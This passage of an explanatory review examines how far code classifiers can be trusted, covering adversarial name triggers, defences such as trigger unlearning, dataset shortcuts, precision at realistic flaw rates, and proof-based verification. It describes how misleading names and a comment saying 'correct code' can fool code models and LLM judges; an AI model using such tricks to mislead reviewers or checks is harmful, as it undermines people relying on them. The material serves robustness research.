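They then tried five defences, most of them designed for planted backdoors. The table shows how often the triggers changed the predictions of detectors trained on Devign.

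| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Remove unusual clusters of training examples | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Remove training examples with suspicious tokens | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| Change the loss to discourage overfitting | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| Clean suspicious tokens from the input | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearn the triggers | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

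Unlearning was the only defence that nearly eliminated the effect in CodeBERT and UniXcoder. It fine-tunes the detector on a small set of examples that break the link between each trigger and its target label. Accuracy changed little, rising from 61.3% to 62.6% for CodeBERT and staying at 65.6% for UniXcoder.

Chen and colleagues attribute these triggers to shortcut learning. Their evidence is good for code search and summarisation, where every trigger they analysed contained at least one word with an unusually strong link to the target. Removing that word weakened the trigger far more than removing another word. The link is less clear for vulnerability detection. The word `Choice` never occurs in Devign and `Token` occurs in only two functions, so the detector can't have learned much about either from that dataset. The trigger search may partly have found odd inputs that the model handles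 badly. The model also unlearned the triggers without losing accuracy, which suggests that they contributed little to its original test score.

Like CausalVul, unlearning removes only the cues that somebody has already found. The low figures in the table come from the triggers used in the search, and Chen and colleagues warn that an undiscovered trigger could still work almost as well as before. They built a better search that avoids words it has already used and finds more varied triggers. A natural next test would be to run this search on a detector after unlearning. The search covers only names, because the method can't search over indentation or program structure.

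### Warning the model, or training it without names

In Face/Off, Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt, separately and together, to reduce the effect of misleading names on code summaries. One included examples with altered names and correct answers. In the other, they warned the model that the names might be wrong and told it to replace them with neutral ones before answering.

The prompts helped, but none recovered all of the performance lost to misleading names. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 with the original names and 12.8 with misleading ones. The best prompt raised the score with misleading names to close to 14.1, the model's score with names similar to the originals, which recovered about a fifth of the loss. A separate program could do the renaming more reliably than the model and keep the misleading names out of the model's input.

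Shen and colleagues instead changed the fine-tuning data for three smaller models. They trained each model on code with its original names, with neutral names, or on an equal mixture of the two. The table shows the summaries' scores.

| Model | Names in training | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| | Neutral | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
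| | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| | Neutral | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| | Neutral | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Fine-tuning on code with neutral names roughly halved the performance gap between code with original names and code with misleading ones, but lowered scores on ordinary code by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The models still relied on names to some extent, probably because they had learned to use them before fine-tuning.

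The mixture gave almost the same benefit on neutral code but raised scores on misleading code by less than one point. A model trained this way seems to learn to work without names when they are missing but still rely on them when they are present. Augmentation has a similar limit.

### What hiding names costs

The same table shows how far scores fall when summaries are made fully independent of local names. If a program replaces the names in both training and use, misleading names have no effect. CodeBERT then scores 15.83 on all code, compared with the 19.50 it could have scored on well-named code. The three models lose 15% to 20%.

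Whether this is worth paying depends on how common misleading names are. Let q be the share of code with misleading names. For CodeBERT, hiding all names is better on average if

19.50(1 − q) + 9.84q < 15.83

which means that q must be above 38%. The corresponding figures are 31% for CodeT5 and 44% for DeepSeek-Coder. Ordinary projects are unlikely to contain so much code with names borrowed from unrelated functions, so hiding names would usually make summaries worse. An attacker, however, can choose misleading names every time.

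The effect of hiding names differs between tasks. Hiding a variable's name barely affected how well models predicted its type when the nearby code made the type clear, and hiding names helped models recognize algorithms in Java methods. For vulnerability detection, Imgrund and colleagues describe variable names as often essential because programmers choose them deliberately, but they didn't train a transformer without them. Researchers could measure any loss in accuracy by training one detector with local names and one without, then comparing them on new projects.

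A cautious approach is to hide only local names, since the name of a function defined elsewhere may be the only evidence of what it does. Even this removes too much information for a classifier that detects hard-coded credentials, which often needs the variable's name to recognise a secret.

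## How far can a code classifier be trusted?

People deciding whether to use a code classifier often know only its published score. The table lists four questions to ask about that score, the failure each question can reveal, and what it can miss.

| Question | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects did the researchers keep out of training? | Reliance on one project's habits or on copied code | Artifacts that run through the whole dataset |
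| What does a reduced-input baseline score? | A test that a model can pass without analysing the code | Whether this model does so, and cues that the baseline doesn't receive |
| How far does the score fall after reformatting and renaming? | Reliance on layout or names | Reliance on other cues, such as dead code |
| Does the model flag a flawed function and pass its repaired version? | Verdicts that depend on the code around the flaw | A model that has only learned what fixes usually look like |

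Researchers can hold out projects for testing more or less strictly. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) reserves 95 randomly chosen projects. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) also pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version and keeps only one function from each security fix. Its second test set contains 648 functions from 217 repositories that appear nowhere in its main data. But if every project in a dataset shares a quirk, as may be the case with BigVul's white space, a detector can rely on it and still do well on the held-out projects.

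Large language models need a further check because their pre-training data may include the test code. In *JavaVulBench* (2026), up to 59% of the test examples may have been in the newest models' pre-training data. But the four strongest models scored higher on the other examples, so there is no sign that earlier exposure inflated their results. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) mostly used commits from after its models' August 2025 knowledge cutoffs. That helps with new flaws, but most of the code in an established project is still old at the time of a new commit.

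A baseline is only informative if it runs on the same test data as the model. Results on rewritten code mean little without results on repaired code. The transformers that Risse and Böhme trained on Devign were fairly stable when code was rewritten, but they did worse than guessing on VulnPatchPairs, which includes repaired code. Users should also ask for a test with misleading names as well as random ones.

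Even good answers to all four questions don't show what share of a classifier's alarms would be correct in a real project, where flaws are much rarer than in most test sets.

### Detectors on whole codebases

*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) tested vulnerability detectors on a new dataset called Real-Vul. The researchers took the ten BigVul projects with the most vulnerabilities, including Chromium and the Linux kernel, and sorted the vulnerable functions by fix date. They put the newest 20%, or 1,110 functions, in the test set. They then added the other functions from a later snapshot of each project, 913,249 in all, so only about one test function in 820 was known to be vulnerable.

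Two of the four detectors they tested had scored well on their original datasets. Both date from 2022 or earlier.

| Detector | Original data: precision | Original data: F1 | Real-Vul: recall | Real-Vul: precision | Real-Vul: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 87% | 93% | 87% | 1% | 2% |
| LineVul | 96% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 2% |

LineVul did worse on Real-Vul partly because vulnerable functions are rarer there than in BigVul. About 6% of BigVul's functions are vulnerable, so LineVul's precision of 96% and recall of 84% on that dataset imply that it flagged only about 0.2% of the safe functions. At the same false-alarm rate, its precision on Real-Vul would have been about a third. In fact it raised 114,629 false alarms there, about 13% of the functions not known to be vulnerable. Some of these may contain undiscovered flaws, but surely not most.

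LineVul probably flagged so much more safe code on Real-Vul partly because much of that code was unlike its training data. BigVul takes its safe functions from security commits, whereas Real-Vul covers whole projects. Lost indentation may also have contributed. Chakraborty and colleagues merged repeated spaces and line breaks to catch duplicates, and if LineVul was given the merged text, it no longer had the indentation that had helped it on BigVul.

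The paper calls overfitting to particular tokens a key issue, but its evidence is weak. The researchers used LIME to list the tokens that pushed LineVul towards predicting "vulnerable", then compared how common those tokens were in false alarms and correct alarms. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13).

LineVul's 90% recall is probably inflated. Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from BigVul, and LineVul had trained on a random 80% of that dataset, so most of those functions were probably in its training data. DeepWukong's two results are also hard to compare, because the researchers trained it on SARD for the first test and on BigVul for the second.

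Training on Real-Vul's older functions helped somewhat. With equal numbers of vulnerable and other functions, LineVul's precision was 11% and its recall 99%. After the researchers added dead code to the training data, mainly to vulnerable functions, precision rose to 37% and recall fell to 65%. They interpret this as less overfitting. LineVul may instead have learned to treat dead code as a sign of vulnerability and so flagged less of the unaltered test code, which would also raise precision and lower recall.

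### New projects and new flaws

Real-Vul's test functions came from the same ten projects as its training functions. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. LineVul, trained on BigVul, had an F1 of 0.91 on BigVul, but 0.13 on ICVul (another collection of real security fixes), 0.02 on Devign and zero on Juliet. It flagged too little, catching only 8% of the flaws in ICVul and 1% of those in Devign. The same detector can therefore raise far too many alarms on one collection of code and very few on another.

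They also collected 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards. The affected files contain 13,326 functions, of which 263 are vulnerable. On these files, the trained versions of LineVul and ReVeal had an F1 between 0.035 and 0.087, whereas flagging every function would score about 0.04. BigVul also includes both projects, so some of the detectors were tested on newer code but not on new projects.

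The October 2026 paper *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* separates the two. Its detector is a version of CodeBERT trained and tested only on pairs of vulnerable and patched code.

| Test pairs | Both versions right |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 39.5% |
| Unfamiliar kind of fix | 22.5% |
| Flaws disclosed in 2024 | 19.8% |
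| New projects | 18.9% |

A detector that ignored the fixes, giving both versions of the code the same label, would get 0% of pairs right. Scoring below the 25% expected from random guessing therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the detector systematically misjudges fixes. Accuracy is more informative. It was 51.7% on new projects, which implies that the detector judged about 28 of the 148 pairs correctly and reversed about 23, so it could hardly tell a flaw from its fix. On the 2024 flaws, it reversed only about 5% of pairs, so it kept some ability to tell them apart.

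Because the data are paired, project identity can't explain the better results on familiar code. The detector may have learned how developers on particular projects write fixes, or it may have handled unfamiliar macros and library calls poorly. Either way, pairing alone didn't make it work on new projects.

Safdar, Mateen and colleagues report a more optimistic result in *Data and Context Matter*. Models trained on their cleaned dataset, VulGate, lost only 4% to 6% of their performance on PrimeVul, while earlier models had lost 40% to 70% on unfamiliar data. However, VulGate includes samples from PrimeVul and nine other datasets. Even if no test function appears in the training data, the two datasets share projects and collection methods, so the small loss is weak evidence of how the models would perform on new projects.

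### What an inflated score does in use

Suppose a company scans 100,000 functions, 1% of them vulnerable. If p is the share of vulnerable functions and a is the detector's accuracy, assumed to be the same on both classes, the share of alarms that are right is

precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Two realistic values for a are CodeT5+'s balanced accuracy of 94.62% on BigVul's original test functions and its average of 59.09% on restyled versions of them.

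| | a = 94.62% | a = 59.09% |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 946 | 591 |
| False alarms | 5,326 | 40,501 |
| All alarms | 6,272 | 41,092 |
| Right alarms per 100 | 15.1 | 1.4 |

About 15 in 100 alarms are right at the higher accuracy, compared with between one and two at the lower. Picking 100 functions at random would find one flaw. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, the company spends 66 minutes on each flaw it finds at the higher accuracy and more than 11 hours at the lower.

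The first detector also raises too many false alarms. It flags 5.38% of safe functions, but would have to flag fewer than 1% for half of its alarms to be right. Arp and colleagues warn that when flaws are this rare, a curve of recall against the false-alarm rate can look excellent even though most alarms are wrong. A user should therefore ask for precision at a realistic share of flaws, or calculate it for that share from recall and the false-alarm rate.

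Safdar and colleagues cite industry guidelines that at most 20% to 30% of a tool's warnings should be false, and Google's limit of 10%. Existing tools often exceed these limits. The same paper cites a large study that found up to 96% of the warnings from rule-based analysers were false.

### Triage, gating and accusations

The harm from a shortcut depends on what happens after an alarm. In triage, a person checks the flagged code, so a false alarm mainly wastes time. But the detector's ranking also determines what reviewers look at first. If it ranks code higher for matching one project's naming style, flaws in differently styled code end up at the bottom of the list. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* shows that a ranking can be of little use on a different project. Its detectors, trained on FFmpeg, placed only 9.6% to 10.5% of QEMU's flaws in the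 top tenth of the list, about what a random order would achieve. Reviewers can detect this problem by also checking a random sample of lower-ranked functions.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which alarms deserve attention. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries*, the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter language model fell from 68% to 54% as the code became less like the training data, but its average confidence fell only from 81% to 78%. The paper proposes measuring how far a function lies from the training examples in a model's internal representation and leaving unfamiliar code to people. The CodeBERT detector was 71.6% accurate on the most familiar 30% of the test functions and 53.4% on the least familiar 40%. Distance from the training examples is a useful warning sign, but the detector still flagged about a third of the patched functions in the familiar group.

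Recent systems can produce much better candidates. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Anthropic's model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By May 2026, outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8% of those. If the firms received the most promising cases first, the rate for the rest will be lower. There are now too few people to check the candidates, so the order of the list matters even more.

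With automatic gating, a detector blocks or allows a code change without anyone reading the code. A false alarm stops legitimate work, which may be a security fix. The CodeBERT detector flagged 50.7% of the patched functions from new projects, so a gate built on it would reject about half of such repairs. Developers who can't find the supposed flaw will look for whatever makes the alarm go away. If renaming a variable or running a formatter works, they will learn to do that, and the same edits can let real flaws through. LLM judges don't solve this problem, since a comment that says "correct code" can make them more lenient.

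Accusing someone of using AI, or of writing a particular program, can do the most harm to an individual. Suppose a school checks 1,000 students' files, one per student, with a detector like Xu and colleagues', and a model wrote 100 of them. The detector flags about 1% of human files and 79% of files that a model wrote from a specification, so the school would accuse 79 students correctly and 9 wrongly. If those 100 students had started their files themselves and let a model complete them, the detector would catch only 12%, and 9 of the 21 accusations would be false.

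An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show how unevenly the errors fall on different students. If a detector treats thorough comments or very regular layout as signs of a machine, a careful student who writes that way will trigger it repeatedly. At a 1% risk per file, a student has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in ten assignments. A student whose style raises the risk to 30% has a 97% chance of at least one and should expect three on average. If one habit caused all three alarms, they are hardly better evidence than a single alarm, even though they look strong together.

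Authorship attribution has the same weakness when a classifier relies on a single habit, such as a contestant's habit of including a template they don't use. A classifier's output should therefore at most prompt a conversation with the person it identifies, who should be told which features led to the result.

### Evidence that anyone can check

One way to avoid these problems is to ask a model for evidence instead of a verdict. The simplest evidence is an input that crashes the program. Anyone can run the program on that input, and the result doesn't depend on the model that found it or on the names in the source code. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that has a language model propose flaws, simulates an attacker with limited powers to rule some out, and tests the rest on the running program.

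A crash proves that something is wrong, but people still have to judge how serious it is and whether an attacker could reach it. Anthropic grades the crashes its models produce on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Failing to find a crash doesn't show that code is safe, because flaws such as a missing permission check may never cause one. A failing test is better evidence of those flaws, provided the test's expected result is correct.

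A machine-checked proof can rule out a kind of flaw for every input within stated limits. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the proof's author needn't be trustworthy because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, so a model that makes a mistake only has to try again. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude has now proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

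The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned what each test looks for into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Indentation and comments can't affect such a result, because compilation removes them.

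The guarantee covers 239 entry points, which are only part of what the libraries can do. It also assumes a particular model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. A library could meet all these conditions and still send private data to the wrong person. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V. Like the Claude proofs, it covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

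People must still decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the difficult part has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but a project Gunton describes supports their argument. It formally verified the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that programs have run correctly. The verification established strong properties for those components, but people later found gaps in what it covered.

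Running a program can't show who wrote it, so an accusation about authorship can't be confirmed the way a crashing input confirms a bug. A school or employer can instead look at earlier drafts and the version history, or ask the person to explain and modify the code. These checks are fallible too, but the accused person can respond to them, which is hardly possible with a classifier's score.
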